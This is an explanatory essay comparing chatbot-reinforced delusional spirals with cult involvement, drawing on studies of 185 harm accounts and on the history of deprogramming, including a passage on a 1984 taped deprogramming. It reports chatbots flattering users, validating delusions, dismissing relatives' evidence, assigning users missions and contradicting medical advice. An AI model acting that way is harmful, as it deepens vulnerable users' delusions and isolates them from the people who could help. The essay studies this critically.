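# What Cult Exit Counseling and Early Psychosis Care Teach About Helping People With AI-Reinforced Delusions

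## Delusions reinforced by chatbots, and why people compare them to cults

An AI-reinforced delusion is a fixed false belief that a chatbot has affirmed or elaborated, whether or not the chatbot caused it. These beliefs usually develop over weeks or months of conversation, as the user and chatbot build on them together. Journalists and researchers call this a delusional spiral. The user may conclude that the chatbot is conscious, that the two of them have overturned physics, or that he has a mission to carry out. Families and companies have little tested guidance on how to respond. Counselors who work with people in cults and clinicians who treat a first psychotic illness have faced similar problems for decades.

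To other people, the early signs of an AI-reinforced delusion can look like enthusiasm for a project. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man it calls David (not his real name), whose friend Michael asked online for a second opinion on some programming. The code either didn't run or did nothing when it ran. Michael then sent thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations in which broken code alternated with musings on spirituality and quantum physics. He believed he had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics and spoke of it as obvious. The two had discussed religion and theories of the world for years, but this time David felt he was talking to a cult member.

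The change can be fast. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) cites a Rolling Stone interview with a teacher whose partner of seven years changed within four or five weeks. He began by using ChatGPT to organize his day and ended up crying as he read her its messages, which called him a "spiral starchild." "He would listen to the bot over me," she said. Friends can notice very little. Michigan Public (2026) describes James, who thought he had to rescue his chatbot, while his friends knew only that he was excited about some AI project.

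Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. Many of them had also started with practical tasks. The conversations drifted toward emotional support or work on a grand theory, and the chatbot praised the work and sometimes became the authority on it. Some participants contacted outsiders or pursued patents. Some lost sleep or money, or strained their relationships.

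### Delusion, psychosis, sycophancy, high-control group

Psychiatry's two main manuals define a delusion in nearly the same way. The American DSM-5-TR describes a fixed belief "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence," and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that such definitions do not clearly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking. This is a problem here because so many of the beliefs that chatbots reinforce concern gods and awakenings.

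Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations (perceiving things that are not there) and disordered thought. A person can have a delusion without the other symptoms. Clinicians use the term "insight" for a person's awareness that an experience or belief may be a symptom.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, comes at least partly from training. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of sample answers. Au Yeung and colleagues explain that raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate.

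A high-control group, often called a cult, closely controls its members' beliefs, contacts and daily life. The Parliament of Victoria's *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, a list from the cult researcher Janja Lalich, puts "concerted efforts at influence and control" at the core of such groups. The list comes with a warning not to treat it as a definitive checklist.

### What 185 accounts contain

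Researchers at King's College London coded 185 accounts of harm that people linked to chatbots (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*). The accounts came from a web form that the Human Line Project, a support group, ran between August 2025 and February 2026. After discarding duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from other people, mostly close relatives and partners. Pairs of clinically experienced raters marked what each account mentioned, and a third rater settled disagreements.

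The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of those 102, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 involved persecutory beliefs, and 47 involved a belief that the AI was conscious. Fifty described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 56.8% mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, and about a fifth mentioned a hospital admission. Four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide. Eight of the 185 accounts mentioned recovery.

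Thirty accounts described ongoing symptoms, and at least 147 did not make clear whether symptoms had ended, so it would be a mistake to read that last figure as a 4% recovery rate. The researchers had no contact details and could not follow up with anyone. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome may have occurred even if an account doesn't mention it. The same caution applies to validation, because in the other 52 delusional cases the chatbot may have disagreed or the writer may have left out its replies.

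How much the questions shaped the answers becomes visible when the two groups stand side by side.

| Feature coded as present | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |

The form for relatives and friends had a direct question about isolation and listed it again among the harms to tick, but it had no questions about earlier diagnoses or recovery. So the combined figure for previous mental illness, 32.4%, is almost certainly too low, and the zero for recovery means very little. Some of the gap in insight is probably real, since a person who has lost insight is unlikely to report the loss. But relatives may also write in mainly about the worst cases.

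The 185 accounts also cannot show how common spirals are. Measuring prevalence requires counting cases within a known population, and this form reached only people who had already decided that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Users who were not harmed had no reason to fill it in, and neither did users who were still sure of their discovery. OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania is based on a known population, but it does not measure how many of that 0.07% hold a belief that the chatbot reinforced.

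Another weakness is the raters' limited agreement on the central measurement, whether an account described a delusion. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A few paragraphs written afterward often do not show how firmly someone believed something.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press calls most of these cases "AI psychosis," and the name fits some of them. Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) describes the first case reported in a peer-reviewed journal, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that she could resurrect her dead brother. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco treated her in hospital for psychosis.

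The label fits other cases poorly. In the King's College data, only 6 of the 185 accounts mentioned hallucinations, and 16 mentioned mania (abnormally raised energy and mood). The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that an earlier set of 17 cases showed clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought he would expect in schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that people may already be using the label for mania without psychotic symptoms, and for emotional dependence that looks more like addiction.

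The right help depends on the underlying condition. Nielsen and Osler give the example of a man convinced that his neighbors are spying on him. He might have schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and the content of the belief does not tell a doctor which to treat. The same is true of a belief that a chatbot is alive. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of escalating disturbance. A substance had set off a manic episode, and the chatbot appeared to back his delusions and contradict medical advice. Explaining to him how language models work would have left the mania untreated. But someone who sleeps, goes to work and holds one wrong theory about physics may get more from a friend who knows physics than from a psychiatric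 ward. At one large medical center, 61% of cases involved a first episode of psychosis, according to Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, so early psychosis care is clearly right for many people, though it may not be right for all.

Nielsen and Osler also suspect that many of the reported cases are acute and transient psychotic disorder, which comes on suddenly, lasts days or weeks and usually clears up. Nobody has tested this. If they are right, a fair number of people would recover whatever their families said, so it would be hard to credit a recovery to any particular conversation.

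The label may still be worth keeping. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognized name would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use, help regulators count harms and put pressure on companies. But Nielsen and Osler worry that users who fear the word "psychotic" will hide their experiences from the friends and relatives best placed to notice trouble. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), use the phrase only as a description and do not propose a new diagnosis.

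### Cause, trigger or color

The strongest view is that a chatbot can bring on delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The usual example is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) opens with his case, then shows in simulation that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. This makes the mechanism credible, but it cannot establish what happened to Torres, and "no history" sometimes means only that no doctor had looked.

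A more common view is that the chatbot acts on an existing vulnerability. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's flattery and errors. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reports on a related proposal by psychiatrists, the "amplification spiral," in which chatbots copy the user's way of speaking, personalize their replies and avoid contradiction. Each of these builds trust or removes friction, and the psychiatrists think the combination can elaborate a false belief well beyond its starting point.

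The weakest claim about chatbots' role is that they only shape the content of an illness that was coming anyway. Delusions have long incorporated new machines. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, whose case was published in 1810. He believed a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him, but looms aren't blamed for his illness. Unlike a chatbot, though, the air loom never answered him. Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis on their own, their enormous use should have led to many more cases. That argument depends on a rate that no one has properly measured.

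Chat logs from a delusional spiral do not show on their own whether the chatbot made it worse. As Mehta, Moore and colleagues point out in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a reply that seems to encourage a delusion has not been shown to harm the user more than a different reply would have, particularly since contradicting a delusion often fails too. Two other pieces of evidence, both weak, suggest that chatbots have some real influence. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the people in reported cases tend to be older than most patients with a first psychosis, and the median age in the King's College accounts was 35. Where those accounts gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI admitted that an update had made one of its ChatGPT models excessively sycophantic, and it also gave ChatGPT a memory that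 carried over between chats. Morrin and colleagues mention this timing, but also the possibility that more people were using chatbots.

The answer affects how a family can help. If the chatbot only shapes what the delusion is about, taking it away changes the subject but leaves the illness in place. If the chatbot sustains the belief, treatment also needs to address the person's continued use of it.

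### The comparison with cults

David used the word "cult" instinctively, but some people who make the comparison have been in cults themselves. Missildine's *The Black River* describes Star, a former cult member who studied manipulation as part of her recovery. She later listed parallels between AI and her own indoctrination, including love-bombing (overwhelming a newcomer with affection), access to secrets, isolation and a single source of truth.

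Isolation has the most evidence behind it, given the King's College figures. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase in which the user withdraws from outside views and confides only in the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study by Stanford researchers, includes a conversation in which the user brought in articles and accounts from people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed both. Cults can dismiss a member's doubts about the group in a similar way.

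The flattery is easy to find in these conversations, as when ChatGPT told the teacher's partner that everything he said was "beautiful, cosmic, groundbreaking." A mission often follows. On Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 227 Maggie Harrison Dupre* (2025), the reporter described users who believe their special language has awakened the AI, and others who settle into what she called a "god/prophet relationship." Some users also share a private vocabulary of spirals and recursion. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Adele Lopez, a software engineer, found a community of users sharing similar codes and glyphs from their chatbots, and named the phenomenon spiralism. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, chatbots told some of these users that they had a special role and should spread the ideas.

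Cult specialists have been more guarded. The cult researcher Matthew Remski likened spiralism to "a shared spiritual hobby with a very powerful and ambivalent agitator" in press coverage that CultNEWS101 (2025) reposted. According to the same coverage, spiralism lacks the structure of a traditional cult.

That gap is even wider in the ordinary case, where one person uses a chatbot alone, with no leader and usually no group. Even spiralism, the main exception, is a weak community. Lopez roughly estimated 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, but Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. A user who leaves a chatbot is therefore rarely shunned by fellow members, but he also has none who might leave with him.

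A cult leader typically wants something from followers, such as money, labor or obedience, but a chatbot has no such plan for its user. The podcast episode *Part Two: How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders* argues strongly for the comparison, but even its host says chatbots can recreate the dynamics of a cult leader "inadvertently." The company behind the chatbot does want people to keep using it, though that falls short of wanting to run their lives. Nielsen and Osler hold companies responsible for design choices that serve their interest in keeping users.

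In other respects the chatbot has a stronger hold than a cult. It is available at any hour and will keep discussing the same subject for as long as the user wants. "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket," Osler told Nautilus. She added that other people, even those who share a delusion, keep their own perspective, whereas a conversation with a chatbot always centers on the user. Much of the doctrine in a spiral also grows out of what the user types, while a cult's doctrine usually exists before the recruit joins.

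The maker can also change a chatbot overnight, which nobody can do to a guru. OpenAI made GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, less flattering, partly in response to reports of delusions. Users protested that ChatGPT felt lobotomized, and by Osler's account the company made it more flattering again within weeks. Nielsen and Osler describe users grieving deeply after such updates and speaking of their AI companions as "killed."

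## Forced deprogramming, and the members who left without it

In the 1970s, some families who could not change a group's leader turned to deprogramming, an intensive attempt, often begun by force, to make a member renounce the group. Ted Patrick, who worked on community relations for California's governor, Ronald Reagan, coined the word in 1971 because he had decided that such groups were "programming" people. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) traces his interest to the Children of God, a Christian sect whose members tried to convert his son and nephew.

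At first, parents could simply visit. Henrietta Crampton, who founded one of the early parents' organizations, recalled that she and others went to the groups' headquarters, talked to their grown children and saw many of them leave. The groups then made contact harder and monitored what little they allowed. Langone (2005), in *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars*, passes on her account, in which parents turned to trickery and abduction only after this. ("NRM" stands for new religious movement, the term many scholars prefer to "cult.")

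In a forced deprogramming, the parents or people they had hired grabbed the member and drove him to a prepared room. They held him there and restrained him if he fought or tried to escape. Some deprogrammers insulted his beliefs or his leader, hoping to stir emotions they thought the group had deadened. The deprogrammers then argued with him for days, often joined by former members who told him what the group had kept from him.

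Nobody surveyed how harsh these sessions usually were. The sociologists Anson Shupe and David Bromley wrote of captives harangued for long periods. Kent and Szimhart reply that deprogrammers preferred ordinary conversation when they could have it, and a Hare Krishna case that a psychologist taped in 1984 fits their description. Szimhart was a deprogrammer himself, so he has a stake in the question. But some of the most lurid evidence against deprogramming was fake, including a manual that surfaced in 1976 and told deprogrammers to starve their captives, keep them awake and have sex with them. The American Civil Liberties Union believed the manual was real and condemned deprogramming soon afterward. Later evidence linked the manual to Scientology.

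### How the courts ended it

Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly granted the parents of cult members temporary conservatorships, sometimes at hearings where nobody represented the member. A conservatorship is a court order that puts one adult in charge of another, usually someone too old or ill to manage alone. Kent and Szimhart describe a foundation in Tucson that used such orders to take more than 70 young people out of their groups in little over a year.

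The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) stopped most of this. Five adult members of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church had challenged orders that put them in their parents' custody. The law covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons." The court held that this wording was too vague to justify taking away an adult's liberty, and that using the law here violated the members' religious freedom. By then, three of the five had signed papers withdrawing from the case. Their lawyers told the court they could not establish whether the first of them, a woman named Underwood, had done so freely. The same doubt applies to anyone who renounces a group while in custody.

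Deprogrammers who acted without a judge's approval risked jail, though juries were unpredictable. Christianity Today's *Ted Patrick Acquitted* explains one defense, under which a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm. It did not always work for Patrick. Time reported that he was sentenced to 60 days for unlawfully imprisoning a 19-year-old Hare Krishna follower. By then he claimed to have carried out 1,000 deprogrammings in four years. His first felony conviction, for abducting a Tucson woman, resulted in a year in jail, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Deprogrammer' gets jail in abduction from cult* (1980).

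Courts sometimes ruled against the groups. In 1988, California's Supreme Court let two former Unification Church members sue the church because its recruiters had denied belonging to it. The court reasoned that the law fully protects religious belief but may restrict religious conduct, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. Deprogrammers had abducted both plaintiffs.

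The case that ended forced deprogramming in North America began when Kathy Tonkin wanted her three sons out of a Pentecostal church in Washington State. The deprogrammer Rick Ross got the two younger boys to leave, which was legal because they were minors. Her eldest, Jason Scott, was 18. Three men handcuffed him, put duct tape over his mouth and drove him for more than two hours to a rented beach house, where Ross argued with him for days until he escaped, according to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*. A criminal jury acquitted Ross. Scott then sued, represented by a Scientologist's law firm, and in 1995 a civil jury awarded him nearly $5 million.

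The Cult Awareness Network, a national group with four paid employees, had to pay $1,087,500 of that. One of its volunteers had put Tonkin in touch with Ross. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) notes that Scott never alleged in his suit that the paid staff knew of the abduction. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit's *Scott v. Ross* (1998), wrote that the case had "put the Cult Awareness Network out of business" for something it had neither authorized nor known about. The network went bankrupt, and opponents of its views took over its name. Kent and Szimhart think the verdict almost certainly marked the end of illegal deprogramming in North America, though parents could still have minors deprogrammed.

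### Langone's survey of 94 parents

Deprogrammers put their own success rate at 75% to 85%. The psychologist Michael Langone was research director of the American Family Foundation, an organization critical of cults. In 1982, he printed a questionnaire in its newspaper, which reached an estimated 1,500 parents of cult members. Ninety-four replied, and he published the results in 1984. Most of the respondents' children had joined one of five large groups, including the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and Scientology.

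Sixty-two of the children had gone through a forced deprogramming, which took 8.5 days on average. Thirty-nine of them (63%) stayed out of the group. The other 23 went back, but 6 later left on their own, bringing the number eventually out to 45 (73%). The 73% figure overstates how well deprogramming worked, because it includes the 6 who left after it had failed.

Other small counts gave similar figures. In an informal tally in Montreal, 15 of 23 people (65%) stayed out, as did about 60% in Bromley's study of the Unification Church. This agreement makes it somewhat less likely that Langone's 63% was due to who happened to write in.

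Still, only about 6% of the parents who received the newspaper answered, and they were probably not typical even of its readers. Ten of the 62 deprogrammings had led to lawsuits, a rate Langone considered far too high to be representative. The survey also relied on parents' memories of what had happened to their children, and all the parents read a newspaper that existed to warn people about cults.

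A more serious problem is the missing comparison group. Measuring what deprogramming achieved would require similar members of the same groups, in for the same length of time, whose parents did not intervene. The closest thing in the survey is the 32 children who were not on the list of forced deprogrammings, 16 of whom had left by themselves. The difference between that 50% and the 73% can't simply be credited to deprogramming, because the comparison isn't fair. A member who quits after two months is gone before his parents can hire a deprogrammer, so he can only count as a voluntary leaver. Parents may also have reserved force for the children who seemed most stuck, or used it on the ones they could still reach. These biases affect the comparison in different directions, and the survey data can't separate them.

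The outcome probably also depended on whom the deprogrammers took. In *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979), Ungerleider and Wellisch interviewed and tested 50 current and former members who had contacted them about deprogramming. They compared members who feared deprogramming, people who had returned to the cult after it, people who had left after it, and people who had left without it. The groups differed in how long they had been in the cult and in how much they resisted deprogramming. Langone raised the possibility that some deprogrammers had taken people who were about to leave anyway.

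### Members who left by themselves

Many members left without being deprogrammed. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied people who attended the Unification Church's weekend workshops. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), about 10% of attendees joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. So about six in ten of those who joined had left within two years. Another sociologist, James Beckford, estimated that roughly three-quarters of the church's British recruits left within one year.

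When so many members leave on their own, any success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose 60 of every 100 new members would leave within two years if nobody interfered. A deprogrammer who abducted all 100 and saw 63 stay out could advertise a 63% success rate, although only 3 more people would have left than without him. He would have got the other 60 out sooner, which might matter a great deal to them and their parents.

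Deprogramming probably still got many people out earlier than they would have left on their own. People leave mostly in the early months, and the former members in Langone's survey had spent an average of 28 months in their groups. Someone who has stayed for two years is unlikely to leave in any particular week, so a renunciation eight days after an abduction is hard to call a coincidence. No one knows how many of those deprogrammed would otherwise have stayed for good.

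Why people left is better documented, though not by much. The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 voluntary defectors from the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God, and compared them with 45 people who were still members. The defectors described a few typical turning points:

- They had more contact with the outside world.
- They fell in love with another member.
- They noticed that the world was not being transformed on schedule.
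- They caught a leader breaking the group's own rules.

Two-thirds of them said the experience had left them wiser, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. In a later study, Wright and a colleague found that parents' disapproval of the group was the most important family factor in whether a young person left.

The former members Beckford studied rarely gave doctrine as their reason for leaving. They were tired, badly fed, homesick or sick of raising money. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left on impulse, sometimes after a chance conversation.

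The psychologist Arthur Dole attacked Wright's study in a *Book Review* (1991). Wright had found his defectors through campus advertisements and their acquaintances, and the groups had supplied the current members. Dole compared the latter to asking Saddam Hussein to pick a representative sample of Iraqis. He also thought it unsurprising that people who had never met a cult counselor didn't use the word "brainwashing." These objections are fair, and they matter most for the finding that two-thirds felt wiser. The accounts of why people left depend less on a representative sample, since they at least show that members could come to doubt a group without an outside professional.

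Some members who left voluntarily still had problems afterward. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 66 former Unification Church members, and about a third reported serious emotional problems after leaving. In the same study, 89% said they had gained something positive from membership, and 53% thought current members should leave. Some of the emotional problems may have begun before membership. Langone cites an earlier Galanter study of the same church in which 30% of members had received counseling before they joined.

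### Did deprogrammed members recover faster?

In 1982, the writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman published a survey of more than 400 former members of 48 groups, 71% of whom had been deprogrammed. About 40% had been abducted. Those who had been deprogrammed said they needed 14 months on average to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and they reported less than half as many lasting effects. Kent and Szimhart recall that many parents took this as scientific proof that deprogramming worked, even when it involved some force.

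This was weak evidence that deprogramming speeds recovery. The respondents were close to the parents' organizations that favored deprogramming, and 44% of them came from one group, the Unification Church. A survey of former members also leaves out everyone who went back to the group and stayed, which in Langone's survey meant 17 of the 62 people deprogrammed by force. Counting only patients who finished treatment omits failures in the same way. Deprogrammed members usually went home to families that had spent heavily to get them back, and often went on to a rehabilitation program. Members who walked out might have had neither, so family support or rehabilitation could explain a quicker recovery.

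Kilbourne (1983), in *The Conway and Siegelman claims against religious cults*, disputed how Conway and Siegelman used the data. Lewis and Bromley (1987), in *The cult withdrawal syndrome*, suggested that observers may have blamed the groups for symptoms with another cause. That cause could be a violent exit, but it could also be the shock of losing one's home, friends and purpose in a single week, which would affect members who left voluntarily too.

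### The brainwashing dispute

The argument over numbers reflected a deeper disagreement about whether members were free in the first place. Clinicians who treated former members thought that the groups had seriously impaired members' judgment. Margaret Singer, a psychologist who interviewed hundreds of them, described practices that narrow attention, limit relationships and devalue reasoning. In the typical sequence Langone describes, a group deceptively presents itself as a kindly authority, learns the recruit's weaknesses, wears down his self-esteem and teaches him that disaster will follow if he strays. By Langone's account, the member still makes choices, but the group has manipulated those choices.

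Supporters of deprogramming concluded from this that removing a member from the group's control restored a legal right he had already lost, because freedom of religion requires freedom of thought. Many clinicians accepted the premise but not the conclusion. Langone believed that cults manipulated people, but he was glad that no state passed a law letting parents seize adult children, because he thought the potential for abuse was too great.

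Most sociologists of religion rejected the brainwashing theory. Their best evidence was that most members left within two years, so the groups' techniques weren't controlling many people's minds. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, argued that the idea survived because it suited the people who promoted it, among them parents, therapists and rival religious leaders. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, saw it as a legal maneuver. The Constitution protects people who freely choose an odd religion, so opponents could get around that protection by saying that members had not chosen freely.

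These scholars also pointed out that deprogrammers, like the cults they accused, isolated a person, controlled his surroundings and pressured him until he renounced his beliefs. On this view, a deprogrammed man who says he was brainwashed may be right that it happened, but the deprogrammers did it rather than the cult. Lewis's *Member versus Ex-member Profiles* reports a high correlation between former members' hostility to their groups and their exposure to the anti-cult movement. Lewis takes this as a sign that the movement taught them what to say.

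The clinicians had good answers to this last point. People whom a group has hurt badly are more likely to seek help from its critics, and that alone would produce the correlation. To test whether former members are simply bitter, Langone compared people who had left the International Churches of Christ with former Catholics, who rated their old church far less abusive. Kent and Swanson (2017) checked the testimony in two court cases between former and current members, and found that most of the former members' information was credible, while current members often lied. Two cases are few, but they are enough to show that courts and researchers should not dismiss former members as a class.

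The turnover figures refute the strong version of brainwashing that Patrick promoted, in which members cannot leave unless someone intervenes. They don't refute Langone's milder version, because a group can manipulate people effectively and still lose most of them. The sociologists were right about coercion in the plain sense of physical force, since the groups mostly recruited through persuasion and deception, while the deprogrammers used handcuffs.

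The two sides disagreed partly because they had met different people. Ten years after Conway and Siegelman's work, Langone surveyed 308 former members of 101 groups. Sixty percent had left with no outside help, and only 13% had been deprogrammed. Langone thinks that meeting people who had left without deprogramming changed his colleagues' views more than any academic argument.

### When force failed

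Many groups told members that outsiders would persecute them for their faith, and an abduction made the warning come true. A member who had heard that hostile forces were influencing his parents was then thrown into a van on their orders. If he resisted deprogramming, he could go back with firsthand evidence that the group had been right. Kent and Szimhart cite writers who found that such members often returned more committed than before, comparing themselves to the early Christians and feeling that they had won a battle. One parent in Langone's survey said that the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting.

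Members probably also felt some reactance, the urge to defend a belief or choice because someone is pressing against it. Even a member who had never been warned about deprogrammers could feel this. Langone thought that some people who would have left after a voluntary conversation would refuse to leave after an abduction because they were angry at their parents.

The groups used the threat of deprogramming. The Children of God published a member's story of surviving two attempts, one of them by Patrick himself, and Christianity Today repeated a rumor that all of the sect's communes displayed his picture. Former Unification Church members told Langone they had been told to injure themselves if deprogrammers took them, so that they would be taken to a hospital where other members could come for them. A failed attempt could therefore endanger the next person targeted, as well as strengthen the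 first person's commitment to the group.

It is uncertain how often force backfired in this way. Nobody measured members' commitment before and after, and those who resisted a deprogrammer may have been the most devoted to begin with. The damage was sometimes temporary. Six of Langone's 23 returnees later left, and some parents said their children came home after a failed attempt because the parents' desperation had moved them. Seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have. Most of those who explained why said it had badly damaged their relationship with the child.

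Dick Anthony, a critic of the brainwashing theory, proposed voluntary counseling as the alternative in *The Fact Pattern behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, and some deprogrammers had already been moving toward it. Bromley found that by the early 1980s deprogrammers were learning that talking to Unification Church members without force often worked just as well, and did less damage to the family when it failed.

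## A deprogramming recorded on tape in 1984

Most descriptions of deprogramming come from people who wanted to defend or stop it. The closest thing to a direct record is a set of tapes from April 1984, when a psychologist sat in on the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna devotee near Philadelphia. In *Deprogramming*, Steve Dubrow-Eichel (1989) narrates the events almost hour by hour. A second article with the same title (Dubrow-Eichel, 1990) counts what the participants said to one another.

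He calls the devotee Ken Butler. Every name in the study except his own is invented. Ken was 22. He had joined the movement after a year of college and had been a full-time devotee for three years.

### The house and the people in it

Curt Miller, who led the team, was one of the few people who still did this work full time. He had once attended a drug program that he considered cult-like. Sandy had belonged to a small Bible-based cult. Greg Stern had been a Hare Krishna devotee until Curt's team deprogrammed him. Brian, a doctoral student in communications, guarded the door and joined in the discussion. The team deliberately waited until the fifth day to bring in Dara, another former devotee, because the movement had taught Ken to look down on women and an assertive woman might have made him defensive early on.

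Security men took four-hour shifts outside Ken's bedroom. His mother, Risa, spent much of the week cooking for everyone to keep her anxiety under control. Curt had deprogrammed the son of the couple who owned the house.

The encounter began with a threat of force. Ken was leaving his aunt's house when the team pulled up in a rented car with his mother inside. He twice refused to get in. Then Curt, Sandy and two security men stepped out, and he got in. On the drive he alternated between rage and assurances that he already had doubts. He asked whether he could end the deprogramming by eating meat or having sex with a woman, since the movement forbade both.

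Curt and Sandy told Ken what to expect. He would read documents, meet former members, and eat and sleep when he liked, and if he still believed after a week he could go back. Sandy reasoned that a devotee who hears what will happen, and then sees it happen, learns that the deprogrammers keep their word. But they were not completely open with him. They left out the two to four weeks of rehabilitation they hoped would follow, and on the second day Curt said they would start again if Ken turned out to be faking.

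Ken soon agreed to stay and listen for at least a day, and Dubrow-Eichel began observing only after that. He argues that the deprogramming had become voluntary by then, which is generous, since a guard still sat outside the bedroom and Sandy stood listening outside the bathroom while Ken used it on the second morning.

### Two days of argument

The deprogrammers started gently on the first evening, asking Ken which temples he had visited and whom he had met. Then Curt read from a binder of articles and the movement's own publications, including reports of gun-running and drug smuggling. Ken mostly replied with doctrine. When he accused the team of doing this for money, Greg calmly answered that he had never met people more money-conscious than the devotees, and Ken said he had kind of noticed that himself.

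The harshest exchange came after midnight. Ken insisted he had never lied to raise funds, and Curt told him he was "lying through your teeth," then apologized for being so heavy. Later that night, Ken admitted he had sold fraudulent "Indian" paintings to art galleries and that police had once arrested him. Curt wondered aloud whether the confession was another con. Before they slept, Curt asked Ken to try skipping his morning chanting, which the deprogrammers believed devotees used to shut out doubt.

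Ken did not chant the next morning, and nobody mentioned it. But he seemed to have moved back toward the movement's beliefs overnight. The movement taught that the sun is closer than the moon and that the moon landings were a hoax, so Sandy had Ken block the light of a bulb with his fist to show how an eclipse works. Ken pointed out that even India had a space program, but then suggested that corrupt Indian politicians might have invented it.

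He conceded points more easily when they concerned things he had seen himself. He admitted that temples he knew had rifles, and then that the unregistered guns had embarrassed him. Toward noon he was doing well over half the talking. Early that afternoon he confessed that he had been planning to escape, and everyone laughed.

That evening, Curt compared versions of the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture on which the movement is based. The translation by the movement's founder, Prabhupada, describes a spiritual home lit by neither sun nor moon, "nor by electricity." Curt observed that people knew nothing of electricity when the text was written. Ken burst out that he had often wondered about that too. This is a weak argument against a religion, because we can learn little about the original from a loose translation. It worked on Ken because the movement had told him the founder's version was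 perfect, and because he had been suppressing the same doubt.

Soon afterward Ken announced that he was finished with the movement but wanted to keep studying the material. Greg joked that something was sticking out of the back of Ken's head. This was the sika, a ponytail-like lock that marks an initiated male devotee. Ken asked whether Greg wanted to cut it off, and Greg said he would be honored. Dinner was vegetarian spaghetti with garlic, which the movement also forbade. Around one in the morning, Ken tearfully thanked his mother and apologized to her.

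### After the ponytail

The team kept going for three more days, partly because they expected some backsliding. They also warned Ken about "floating," their term for slipping back into the trance-like state they associated with the cult.

Ken had stayed up until 2:30 reading Curt's binder, and on the third day he was finding contradictions on his own. The talk broke up into ordinary conversations in the kitchen and by the pool. A documentary about the movement's boarding schools upset him badly. Children in it said that staff hit them with sticks, and that they did not want to go home because the spiritual master had told them not to. "I relate to this," Ken said. Curt had already brought up Ken's father, who had constantly criticized Ken, and suggested that this might have left Ken vulnerable to a stern guru. They spent the evening watching films about Jonestown, the Unification Church and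 the Nazi SS.

On the fourth day, Ken started to criticize the critics, saying that different temples had different rules and not all of them required cold showers. Curt worried that Ken was slipping and responded with a long list of criminal charges against devotees. Ken was right that the temples differed, so this response arguably taught the wrong lesson to a man learning to think for himself. Dubrow-Eichel also felt uneasy about the volume of material. He compared it to the information overload that critics accuse cults of using, and thought the only difference was that this material seemed to be true.

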